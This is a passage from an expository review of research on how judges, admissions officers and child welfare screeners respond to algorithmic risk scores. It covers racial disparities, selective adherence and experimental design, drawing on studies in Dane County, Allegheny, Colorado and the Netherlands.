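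Suppose 50 of the 195 committed a new crime. The judge was wrong about those 50, and the algorithm would have been wrong about the other 145, which is 95 more mistakes. The algorithm could have been right about all of the 89 or wrong about all of them, so in total it would have made between 6 and 184 more mistakes than the judge. Even at the low end of that range, the judge was more accurate. If 60 of the 195 had committed a crime, the range would run from 14 fewer mistakes to 164 more, and we could not tell which was more accurate. The range is narrower for the half with reports, because the judge released more of the people the algorithm favoured releasing and so left fewer outcomes unknown.

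In the actual data, the algorithm-only rule would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. This pattern was strongest for non-white people. The algorithm also made significantly more mistakes overall about new crime and violent crime for this group. Several comparisons were inconclusive for white people and for women. A county that required judges to always follow the algorithm might therefore have made their decisions less accurate, especially for non-white defendants.

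This preference for the judge depends on the weight given to each kind of mistake. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary demand for cash counts at least 1.63 times as much as a wrongful release. For violent crime, a weight of 0.35 is enough. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data favoured the algorithm.

This result is compatible with the finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, because their comparison held release rates equal, so only the ranking of defendants mattered. The Dane County comparison evaluates the actual recommendations, which also depend on the cut-off. The algorithm recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, whereas the unaided judge demanded it in 25 percent. Some of the algorithm's extra mistakes may therefore come from the county's formula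 and not from the scores. An evaluator could test this with the framework, which works for any rule that can be applied to the case files.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used this flexibility to test Llama 3, a large language model, by giving it the facts behind the scores and asking for a decision. Its decisions also included more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's. More capable models now exist, but any model given only those facts would lack the police account that the judge reads. They also looked for cases where showing the report would help. The best rule they found showed it only for people with high scores and a warning flag for violence, which lowered the error rate by just one percentage point.

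The framework avoids the strong assumptions behind principal strata because it depends only on what a person would do if released. Cash bail therefore counts as correct for someone who would offend with or without it, even though it prevents nothing. If bail changes the behaviour of only 5 percent of people, many "correct" demands for cash are of this kind, so decisions can become more accurate by this measure without reducing crime.

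### Two scores for the same college applicant

An experimenter could measure how strongly people respond to a score by showing them a false one, but in a real decision this would harm someone. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this at a selective American university. They built two models with the same method and about the same accuracy, one trained on one year of admissions and the other on two. Each model predicted an applicant's chance of admission as a score from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 cycle, the researchers randomised which model's score the admissions officers saw.

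The two scores differed for 14,305 applicants. Officers admitted about 4.4 percent of these applicants when they saw the higher score, compared with 4.0 percent when they saw the lower score. The difference of 0.42 percentage points is not statistically significant, and the 95 percent interval runs from −0.2 to 1.1 points. Larger disagreements between the models did not produce consistently larger effects.

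Lee and colleagues conclude that officers were not substantially swayed by which score they saw. That is right in percentage points, but admission is so rare here that an increase of 1.1 points would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The finding may also be particular to this setting, because the officers were experienced, read essays and recommendation letters, and received the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, with no recommended decision.

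The experiment allows no conclusion about selective adherence. Seeing the higher score raised admission by 1.6 points for applicants from underrepresented minorities and by 0.25 points for everyone else. The difference between these effects is uncertain because the minority estimate is based on only 1,740 applicants, and its interval runs from about −1.2 to 3.8 points. Neither group's effect was significant, but that does not show that the effects are equal. Because every officer saw a score for every applicant, the experiment also cannot show whether providing scores widened or narrowed the gaps between groups.

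### Randomising by case or by decision-maker

Both experiments randomised by case, so the same people made decisions under both conditions. This prevents a strict judge from making the advice look harsh. The alternative is to randomise by decision-maker, giving some judges the score in every case and others in none. Cases before the same judge tend to have similar results, so each additional case then adds less information. If each judge hears m cases, and a share ρ of the variation in decisions comes from differences between judges, the sample is worth:

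effective number of cases = total cases / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Suppose 20 judges hear 100 cases each and ρ is 0.05. The 2,000 cases then give about as much information as 336 independent ones. Estimates of a group gap lose less precision, because a judge's general strictness affects both groups and largely cancels out in the difference. But judges also vary in how unevenly they treat groups, and a trial needs enough judges to capture this. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how design choices change the measured effect of advice. It points out that the interim analysis concerns a single judge. Another judge might use the same report quite differently for different groups.

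The drawback of randomising by case is spillover, where advice in one case affects decisions in another. A judge who reads reports all morning may learn which facts raise the score and apply that lesson to afternoon cases that have no report. Suppose advice would raise a judge's release rate from 60% to 70%, but what the judge learns also raises the rate in cases without advice to 66%. The trial would show an effect of 4 points instead of 10. If the lessons apply mainly to one group's cases, the estimated effect on the gap between groups will also be wrong.

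Imai and co-authors looked for spillover by testing whether decisions depended on how many cases had come with reports on the previous hearing day. They found no sign of it (p = 0.71), but the test could reliably detect only a very large effect, multiplying the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. It would also miss slow learning, because the share of cases with reports stayed near half throughout, while the judge's knowledge of the tool would have grown over months. Using only each person's first arrest rules out effects from the judge remembering that person's earlier score, but not from the judge learning how the tool works.

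An evaluator with enough judges can measure spillover by randomising both judges and cases. Some judges never see a score, and the rest see one in a random half of their cases. If judges who sometimes see scores decide their unscored cases differently from judges who never see them, advice has spilled over, and the evaluator can check whether the spillover is equal across groups of defendants.

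## Child welfare screening

Child welfare screeners often narrowed the gap between groups when they departed from an algorithm's advice, whereas judges in Kentucky widened it. Researchers have studied screening with most of the designs described so far, including before-and-after comparisons and randomised trials. They have also used a technical fault that worked a little like an experiment. It is hard to judge whether a smaller gap in investigations is an improvement, because it could leave some children in danger.

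### From a call to an investigation

Pennsylvania classifies reports of maltreatment before a county decides how to respond. A report that meets the state's legal definition of abuse must lead to an investigation, whatever the algorithm's score (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). Most reports in Allegheny County allege neglect instead, and for these the call screener decides whether to investigate.

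If the screener screens in a report, an investigator visits the family and speaks to people such as teachers and relatives. The investigator must finish within 60 days. The county may then close the matter, open a case for services or monitoring, or seek a court order to remove the child.

Before the county introduced the tool in August 2016, screeners could look up a family's records, including earlier reports, foster care and arrests. But they had little guidance on how to weigh this material, and the county could not check whether they had read it. Screeners also never found out what happened to the families afterwards, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes.

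The first version of the tool, which the earliest studies cover, combined two models. One predicted whether a child would be removed from home, and the other predicted whether the child would be reported again. Each model gave every child on the report a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score across all the children and both models. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, a "mandatory screen-in" flag appeared, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to screen the report out. A household with removal scores of 6, 9 and 18 therefore got the flag, and larger families had more chances to get it. The flag made it harder for screeners to override the tool by screening out a high-scoring report, but didn't discourage them from screening in a low-scoring one.

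### Screeners caught many wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) tests whether screeners followed the incorrect scores that the fault displayed. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The researchers recalculated the scores that screeners had seen between August 2016 and December 2017 and found that most of the errors were small.

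Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 percent of the others. If they had simply followed the displayed score, both groups would have had the same chance of an investigation. Of the reports they screened in, more than half of those whose displayed score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others, so the extra investigations seem to have found real needs.

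Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Over most of the range, they treated reports with these scores much like correctly scored ones. They did somewhat better at the top of the range, where they screened in 66 percent of all flagged reports but 57 percent of those flagged by mistake.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) is a fuller version of the study. After adjusting for the screener, the month and the type of allegation, it found a slight automation bias in screeners' responses to the flag. When the flag was missing by mistake, the odds of an investigation were about 20 percent lower. A mistaken flag roughly doubled the odds, though the 95 percent interval for that estimate just includes no effect.

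Whether the fault affected a family depended partly on what was in the family's records, so some of the affected families may have differed in other ways that screeners noticed. Screeners could also see the correct history in the county's database, and many had learned to read it before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that the decisions of less experienced hotline screeners matched the score more closely than those of colleagues who had worked without it. This pattern did not differ by the children's race, but it suggests that staff who have always had the tool might catch fewer of its errors.

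### How overrides narrowed the racial gap

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared four years of Allegheny decisions with those that the scores alone would have produced. Under the scores alone, the screen-in rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, while in the actual decisions it was 9 points higher. The county later supplied corrected data, and the main finding held when the team reran its calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

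Workers told the researchers they looked at a family's whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limits. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by members of the same team, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. A prison term ten years ago, the worker said, "has nothing to do with what's going on today." If police have arrested members of one group more readily, ignoring old records will narrow the gap even if the worker never thinks about race. The summary leaves open whether workers meant to reduce the disparity.

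These explanations are plausible, but a fall from 20 points to 9 does not in itself show good judgement, since equal override rates also shrink a gap in the advice. Suppose workers dismiss 30% of the reports that the scores favour investigating, and investigate 25% of the rest, whatever the family's race:

gap = 20 × (1 − 0.30 − 0.25) = 9 points

Fogliato and colleagues found that in the tool's first 17 months, workers overrode it at similar rates across races, yet the racial gap in their decisions was much smaller than under the algorithm alone. The gap thus narrowed without selective adherence. A narrower gap does not show that the overrides were informed, since workers who tossed a coin for every report would remove the gap completely. To tell informed overrides from careless ones, an evaluator has to find out how the children fared.

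Rittenhouse and colleagues object to comparisons with an algorithm-only rule because the Allegheny tool was not designed to work without human supervision. They instead compare screeners who had the tool with those who did not.

### Before and after the tool arrived

Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom had helped develop the tool, studied neglect reports from 2010 to 2020. More than half of the county's reports involve a Black child, although only 13.5 percent of its residents are Black. Before August 2016, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The gap was 6 points among reports that would have had the same score, and 8.8 to 10.5 points among children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment.

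After the tool came into use, the overall gap shrank by 3.3 points and the gap at equal scores by 3.1. Most of the change came from high-risk reports, for which the software preselects an investigation. Such a default can narrow a gap by raising the lower rate. De-Arteaga and colleagues had earlier found some evidence of this among reports that qualified for the flag, where screen-in rates rose for both races but slightly more for white children.

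The racial gap in removals within three months of a report also fell, by about 1.7 points, or 48 percent. For this outcome, Rittenhouse and colleagues could use reports that go straight to investigation under state law as a comparison group, because the tool was not used to screen them.

Fogliato and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant change in racial gaps after the tool came into use. The two results may be compatible. Fogliato's team used earlier data, which stop at the end of 2017, and a stricter test of significance, and a change of 3 points is hard to detect in their smaller sample.

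### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial of a similar tool in one of Colorado's largest counties, which is 92 percent white and richer than the American average. From November 2020 to March 2022, households were randomly assigned to have their scores either visible to staff or hidden, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The analysis covers 2,832 reports naming 4,681 children, only 170 of whom were Black.

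Three or four teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. Someone read out the allegation and, if the team had access to the score, looked it up. The team then discussed the case until everyone agreed. The score had the same scale and meaning as Allegheny's current one. It summarised the family's past, mainly its contact with the agency, and did not include the new allegation. The tool had no threshold and did not recommend a decision. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

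Grimon and Mills measured harm to children through hospital records from the whole state, starting 30 days after the report. Their index combines six counts:

- high-priority admissions
- injuries
- avoidable emergency visits
- visits linked to drugs or alcohol
- confirmed maltreatment
- assault or self-harm

Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Injury visits fell by 21 percent, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child (p = 0.07). The share of children in the most harmed 1 percent of the sample fell from 1.5 to 0.6 percent (p = 0.004), although the researchers had not registered that test in advance.

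The researchers had chosen the hospital outcomes beforehand, but not the way of combining them. None of the six outcomes was significant at the 5 percent level on its own. A simpler measure, which counts each relevant visit once, fell by 13 percent with a p-value of 0.10. This is fairly good evidence of a benefit, but a second trial could still overturn it.

Investigators found injuries on 11 percent of the children whom teams screened in with the score, compared with 6 percent without it. Teams did not achieve this by following the score. With or without it, they screened in about 30 percent of children, and high-scoring children were about as likely to be investigated as low-scoring ones. With the score, teams also wrote about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often in their notes. Having a ready summary of the family's history may have left them more attention for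 the new allegation. An auditor who measured only adherence would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

### The gap under three regimes

Without the score, teams were 20 percentage points more likely to screen in Black children than other children, and with the score this gap was about 7 points. The 13-point drop is not statistically significant, and its 95 percent interval runs from a drop of 34 points to a rise of 8.

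The whole change came from children with below-median scores. For them, the gap fell from 43 points to 2 in the regression table, though the paper's text gives the first figure as 60. This drop is statistically significant, but some of the groups behind it contain only a few dozen children, and the preregistered version of the test was not significant. Among children with higher scores, the gap stayed at about 11 points. In Allegheny, the gap narrowed mostly among high-risk reports, perhaps because the default applied to those reports.

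No team let the score decide alone, and state law would have prevented it, so Grimon and Mills inferred the results of an algorithm-only rule from the households without scores. They ranked the children by predicted risk and assumed that the county would investigate the top 30 percent. The ranking alone determines which children would be investigated, so estimating the gap in investigations requires no assumptions about outcomes.

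The algorithm-only rule would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided teams' decisions did. Grimon and Mills estimated wider gaps by race, ethnicity, gender and income under this rule than under teams with the score, though some of the differences are imprecisely estimated. For Black children, the estimated gap was smaller under teams with the score than under either unaided teams or the algorithm alone. In the other three comparisons, unaided teams had shown no clear gap, so the improvement was mainly over the algorithm.

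Estimating harm under the algorithm-only rule takes more guesswork. If the team and the rule agreed, Grimon and Mills use the child's actual outcome. If the team investigated and the rule would not have, they assume that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the algorithm. If the team dismissed the report and the rule would have investigated, they subtract an assumed benefit of investigation from the child's harm index. For example, if an investigation lowers harm by 0.5, a child with an index of 0.8 would have had 0.3. The result can never fall below the index of a child with no hospital visits.

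When the assumed benefit was 1 standard deviation or less, teams with the score did better than this best case for the algorithm, but the difference was not significant. The trial's evidence that the combined system was safer than the algorithm alone is therefore weaker than its evidence that the system was more equal.

Grimon and Mills also examined whether requiring an investigation at the top score of 20 would have helped. Children with that score whom teams screened out without seeing it went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams had the score, the figure was about 0.1 (p = 0.07 for the difference). The requirement might have corrected some of the unaided teams' mistakes, but it would probably add little once teams can see the score.

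### What caseworkers do with a score

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of 41 screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The meetings covered 207 reports, and only randomly chosen teams could see a score.

Teams ignored scores in the middle of the range. One worker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number" and another described such scores as "useless". The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who later entered care. A team could have used these percentages to choose a cut-off, but nobody discussed them.

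Workers did pay attention to very high and very low scores. They accepted such a score without question if it matched the decision the team already favoured, and otherwise looked for faults in the tool. They suspected that it gave too much weight to old history or to alcohol, and pointed out that it could not take into account a recent divorce or an injury described in the new report. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the family's past problems.

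Only two scores, a 16 and a 20, changed a decision, and both times the team moved towards an investigation. Across all the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between the score and the decision.

The study has no results by race, but it suggests one way selective adherence could arise. If workers question a score only when it surprises them, and they expect more danger in one group of families, they will accept a high score for that group but question the same score for another. Coding the transcripts by race would be a first test of this.

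The scores may have had so little effect partly because Douglas County's teams were told to look at them after their initial discussion, too late for the scores to direct their attention to the right questions. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams saw the score before they deliberated. The two counties differ in other ways too, but an evaluator could test whether timing matters by randomising when teams see the score.

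### Were the children as safe?

Investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, so families benefit from being spared unnecessary ones. But a smaller gap in investigations between groups is an improvement only if the children in each group are no less safe. The Colorado trial allows a direct check of safety because its harm index covers children whom teams screened out as well as those they screened in. The gaps in harm are given in standard deviations of the index.

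| Group, compared with other children | Harm gap without the score | Change with the score | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 0.38 | −0.23 | 0.55 |
| Hispanic children | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.16 |
| Girls | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| Low-income children | 0.11 | −0.06 | 0.17 |

All four gaps narrowed, but none of the changes is statistically significant. The estimate for Black children matters most, because teams investigated that group less, and it is also the least certain. Its 95 percent interval runs from −0.97 to 0.51, so the data do not rule out that harm to Black children rose by half a standard deviation relative to other children, which is ten times the tool's average benefit.

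Allegheny has far more Black children in its records, but the studies there rely on outcomes that the agency itself helps to produce. A removal or a confirmed case of maltreatment requires someone to look into the family. If s is the share of children whom the agency investigates, and d₁ and d₀ are the chances that harm comes to light with and without an investigation, then:

recorded harm = true harm × [s·d₁ + (1 − s)·d₀]

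Suppose that 10% of the reported children in a group suffer harm, and that the agency learns of 80% of the cases in families it investigates and 30% of the cases in other families. If it investigates 60% of the group, it records harm to 6% of the children. If it cuts investigations to 40%, it records harm to 5%, although just as many children suffer harm. Even if the true figure rose to 11%, the recorded figure would be 5.5%, and the cut would still look like an improvement.

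This problem affects one of the main results from Allegheny. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that missed dangers and needless investigations both became less common for Black and white children. But they define these mistakes by whether the child was later removed, and removals depend on which families the agency visits. De-Arteaga and colleagues checked screeners' judgement against services that the agency offers only after an investigation, so their check has the same weakness.

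Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, studied 121 counties in eight states and found that confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1 percent after agencies adopted risk-scoring tools. The fall was concentrated among low-risk, Black and Hispanic children. Fewer of these children may have been maltreated, or investigators may have confirmed less of the maltreatment that occurred.

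*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a newer randomised trial in Northampton County, in which supervisors received a risk score for some of 4,752 children. The score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and it reduced later reports of maltreatment. There was no evidence that it widened racial gaps. Later reports are a better measure than removals because they usually come from outside the agency. But they still depend on who is watching, and a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the first report.

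The Colorado results show that the source of a report can matter. With the score, repeat reports from the police fell by 12.5 percent, while those from schools rose by 7.6 percent. Neither change is significant, but a count of all reports would combine these opposite changes.

Hospital records avoid much of this problem, but not all of it. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies suggesting that doctors are more likely to report possible abuse when a child is Black and to overlook it when a child is white. That bias could affect diagnoses of maltreatment, but it should have less effect on a count of broken bones. An investigation can also lead to a medical examination that reveals old injuries, so Grimon and Mills left out the first 30 days. Leaving out 60 days gave a similar result.

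A trial that used hospital records in a county like Allegheny could settle more than either existing body of evidence. It would need to include more than 9,000 Black children to estimate the change in their harm gap to within 0.1 standard deviations, if their outcomes varied as much as in Colorado.

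## Experiments with simulated cases

Simulated cases let researchers change a family's race, which a trial in a working agency cannot do even if it randomizes who sees a score. Some participants read a short file and make a decision, while others decide from the same file with only the name, score or adviser changed. If the two groups' decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the altered detail must be the reason. Court records never allow this comparison. Researchers also use simulated cases to study hiring decisions.

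| What the researcher changes | What a difference in decisions shows |
|---|---|
| The person's group | Whether people treat the groups differently |
| Whether there is advice | What the advice changed |
| Who gave the advice | Whether people trust an algorithm more or less than a person |
| The group and the advice together | Whether the same advice has a different effect for each group |

Only the last comparison isolates selective adherence. Suppose advice to detain raises the detention rate for a file from 40% to 60% when the defendant is Black, and from 30% to 40% when the defendant in the same file is white. The advice adds 20 points in the first case and 10 in the second, so uneven adherence accounts for 10 points of the final 20-point gap. The other 10 points exist without the advice. Researchers who used only the files with advice would find the 20-point gap but couldn't tell how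 much of it came from uneven adherence.

### Scores that raised risk estimates more for Black defendants

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read 25 short profiles of real American defendants and estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. The profiles gave the defendant's age, charge, record, race and gender. Some randomly chosen participants also saw a risk score from a model that left out race and gender and was about as accurate as the tools courts use. All 500 defendants had been released, so the researchers knew how each had behaved and could pay a bonus for accurate estimates.

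To measure how far the score moved people, Green and Chen compared the two sets of participants on the same defendant:

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average estimate without the score, t is the average estimate with it, and r is the score. If the score is 50%, and people estimate 30% without it and 42% with it, its influence is 0.6. An influence of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it.

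The score's average influence was 0.61. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, it lowered estimates almost equally for Black and white defendants. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants (p = 0.02). Green and Chen call such patterns "disparate interactions".

The difference is smaller than these ratios suggest. Higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a difference of 1.2 points that was not quite significant (p = 0.076). It was significant when the analysis treated every estimate as independent, but estimates by the same person or about the same defendant tend to be similar. The difference in influence also appeared only where the score was about 10 points above the unaided estimate. Because the ratio divides by this small gap, a shift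 of a point or two changes it a great deal.

Participants with and without the score judged the same defendants, but the Black and white defendants were different people, and the Black defendants had longer criminal records on average. Green and Chen therefore adjusted for criminal record and charge. Race still predicted how strongly a higher score influenced participants, as did the number of prior convictions.

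They also looked at how the participants who saw the score departed from it.

| Estimate, compared with the score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| The same | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lower | 29.2% | 37.2% |

Participants matched the score equally often for both races, so the difference was entirely in the direction of their departures from it. After adjustment for the defendant's record and other characteristics, race no longer predicted the departures, but prior arrests, convictions and missed court dates did. Participants seem to have counted the record twice, since the score already included it. Someone who does this will add more risk for Black defendants even without considering race.

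Despite this, the score made estimates more accurate for both groups. Participants without the score gave a risk of 50 percent or more to 17.7 percent of the defendants who went on to behave well. Participants with the score made this mistake for 14.8 percent, and the model alone made it for 10.1 percent. For each race, the score closed about 39 percent of the gap between unaided participants and the model. Participants with the score still made the mistake about twice as often for Black defendants (18.3 percent) as for white defendants (9.0 percent), but the model and the unaided participants also had higher error rates for Black defendants.

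### Repeating the experiment

Green and Chen ran a larger version in 2019 to see whether the pattern depends on how people receive the score. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, 1,156 people judged 40 defendants each, drawn from a new set of 300. One group had no score, and the other five received it in different ways:

- as a number
- as an answer already filled in, which they could change
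- with an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered it
- only after making an estimate of their own
- with immediate news of what the defendant had done

In all five groups, a score above the unaided estimate had more influence for Black defendants than for white defendants, and the difference was significant in three groups. Among people who saw only a number, the influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a much wider gap than in the first experiment. Telling people the outcome after each case left the gap just as wide and made estimates less accurate. Many participants responded by guessing close to 0% or 100%.

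The gap in influence was smallest, at 0.07, among people who made their own estimate before seeing the score. Part of that improvement could come from how influence was measured, because Green and Chen compared these people with their own first answers and everyone else with the average answer of the group without a score. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing everyone's final estimates with the score. Relative to the score, the estimates of people who saw only a number were on average 2.3 points harsher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The difference was 0.6 points among people who estimated first.

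In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) repeated the estimate-first version with 220 new participants and the same 300 defendants. They again found the gap in influence, but not the gap in departures from the score. The latter had been small and only borderline significant in the original, so its absence is not very surprising. The influence gap disappeared when a second model was used to show people the score only when it was likely to help them.

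Their data also allow a comparison of people alone, the algorithm alone and the two together. Noti and Chen counted an estimate above 30% as "high risk" and then compared the ratings of Black and white defendants whose actual behaviour was the same. A gap between these ratings is a form of unwarranted disparity. People without advice were 9.4 percentage points more likely to rate the Black defendants as high risk, and people who always received advice were 15.2 points more likely. The algorithm alone had the widest gap, although race was not one of its inputs. Advice therefore made people more accurate but also widened the gap in their ratings, which remained narrower than the algorithm's.

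Repeating an experiment with new participants but the same cases tests only whether the result holds for other participants. If the 178 Black defendants in the set of 300 happened to have unusual records, both later studies would share the resulting error. The first experiment drew a separate sample of 500 defendants, which makes the evidence for the influence gap stronger than either later study could alone.

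Decisions also depend on how people weigh risk against other aims. A judge may think that a defendant has a 40% chance of missing court and release them anyway. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether seeing a risk score changes this weighting. Their 2,140 lay participants became more sensitive to risk in bail decisions when they saw a score, and this shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. A score can thus widen a gap even if people interpret it the same way for everyone, because it leads them to give more weight to a factor on which the groups differ.

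### Judges sentencing a poorer and a richer defendant

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan found a much larger shift of this kind among real judges in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020). They gave 340 judges with sentencing experience a written case about a drug offence and asked them to choose between probation, jail and prison. They varied only the defendant's social position and whether the file included risk assessment information. The defendant was either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree.

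Palo Alto University summarizes the study, with long extracts, in *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, which gives the probability that a judge chose jail or prison.

| | Poorer defendant | Richer defendant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% | −13.7 points |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% | +16.8 points |

The information raised the poorer defendant's chance of incarceration by 15.4 percentage points and lowered the richer defendant's by 15.1. Its average effect across the two defendants was almost zero.

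Skeem and her co-authors explain the reversal by noting that judges must consider both blame and future crime when sentencing, and that poverty can make an offender seem less to blame but more likely to reoffend. Judges without risk information may have thought mostly about blame and seen hardship as a partial excuse. Risk information may have led the other judges to think about future crime and count the same hardship against the defendant. This remains a conjecture because the judges gave sentences but not their reasoning. It is consistent with Green and Chen's finding that lay participants also gave risk more weight once they had a score.

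The case did not isolate social class, because a judge could reasonably believe that a steady job lowers the risk of reoffending, whatever the person's background. That belief would not justify a harsher reading of the same score if the score already took work and education into account, as some tools do. The judge would then be counting those factors twice, the same error Green and Chen found with criminal records.

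The estimate of the reversal is also imprecise. If the judges were divided evenly, about 85 read each version. The gap between the defendants changed by 30.5 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 51 points. The researchers had tentatively expected no such interaction, so replicating the result is more important. They chose a case in which either probation or incarceration was defensible, and they did not vary the defendant's race. They warn that the effect is probably weaker in a real courtroom.

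### The Dutch experiments that introduced "selective adherence"

In all these American experiments, the score came from a statistical tool, so none of them can show whether people would treat a human adviser's opinion the same way. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021), ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants decided about teachers' contracts at a school. One teacher had a low predicted score from either an algorithm or a human expert, but other evidence in the file contradicted it, so participants who dismissed that teacher were following the advice despite the evidence.

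The first study, with 605 participants, tested automation bias by comparing how likely people were to follow an algorithm and a human expert. They were not significantly more likely to follow the algorithm. The comparison only measures extra deference to the algorithm, so participants may still have deferred too much to both advisers.

The second study, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's name. The table gives the share of participants who dismissed the low-scored teacher.

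| Source of the low score | Moroccan name | Dutch name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 11.6% | 10.6% | 1.0 point |
| Human expert | 12.9% | 6.2% | 6.7 points |
| Both combined | 12.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 points |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc based their finding of selective adherence on the bottom row. The result meets the usual 5 percent standard on a one-sided test (p = 0.042) but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.083). A one-sided test counts only gaps in the predicted direction. That is defensible when a theory makes a clear prediction, but the researcher cannot then treat a gap in the opposite direction as a finding.

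The result is a weak basis for claims about algorithms because almost all of the gap comes from people who received the human expert's advice. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 7 points with algorithmic advice and from 1 to 12 points with human advice. The difference between the two gaps is not significant. The study therefore does not show that algorithmic advice is safer than human advice, and it gives even less support to the claim that it is worse.

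The bottom row also doesn't show whether the gap comes from selective adherence or simple prejudice. Participants who were more willing to dismiss a teacher with a Moroccan name for any reason would have produced a similar gap. To rule that out, an experimenter needs to show participants the same teachers with no score or with a high one. If people follow advice when it matches a stereotype, a Moroccan name should make them more likely to accept a low score and less likely to accept a high one. Prejudice alone would make them more likely to dismiss the teacher even without a score.

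The study still provides modest evidence that people more readily accept a bad report despite contradictory evidence when it is about someone from a minority. It was a reasonable start for a new line of research. It is often the first study cited for the claim that officials follow algorithms selectively, but the gap it measured for that claim was 1 point.

### After the childcare benefits scandal

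The third study tested 1,345 civil servants for selective adherence, shortly after a scandal over the kind of discrimination it was meant to detect. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. A risk model that helped select applications for checks used nationality as a factor, and families with a migrant background were among those hit hardest. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

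Alon-Barkat and Busuioc regard the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an illustration of their theory, since officials acted on suspicions that matched a stereotype. But the scandal is a poor test of the theory, because the model itself singled out people without Dutch nationality and the rules forced families to repay large sums over small errors. Even if officials had followed every signal from the model, they would still have harmed families without Dutch nationality more than others.

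The civil servants showed no sign of selective adherence against the minority. They dismissed the low-scored teacher in 5.0 percent of cases when the name was Moroccan and 8.3 percent when it was Dutch. As in the earlier studies, they did not follow the algorithm significantly more than they followed the human expert.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms. But the civil servants may instead have guessed the purpose of the study and given the answer that would look best. Experience or training in public service may have protected them from selective adherence even before the scandal. Or the gap in the second study may have been due to chance. No comparable sample of civil servants took the test before the scandal, so we can't tell which explanation is correct.

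Chance in the second study is not enough by itself to explain the reversal, though. The two studies' results differ by 7 points, with a standard error of about 2.5 if both samples were split evenly between the two names. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance. The statistical evidence for the reversed gap in the third study is also somewhat stronger than for the original gap in the second. Something about the participants or the timing probably changed the answers. Decisions at work may not have changed, however, because participants gave up nothing by being fair to an invented teacher.

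### From staged decisions to real ones

Participants in online experiments differ from judges in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10 percent of judges believed that a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. Judges who distrust scores would be influenced less by them, which leaves less room for that influence to differ by race. But race may have a stronger effect in court, because a judge sees a defendant's face and hears their name, while the participants read the word "black" or "white" in a profile.

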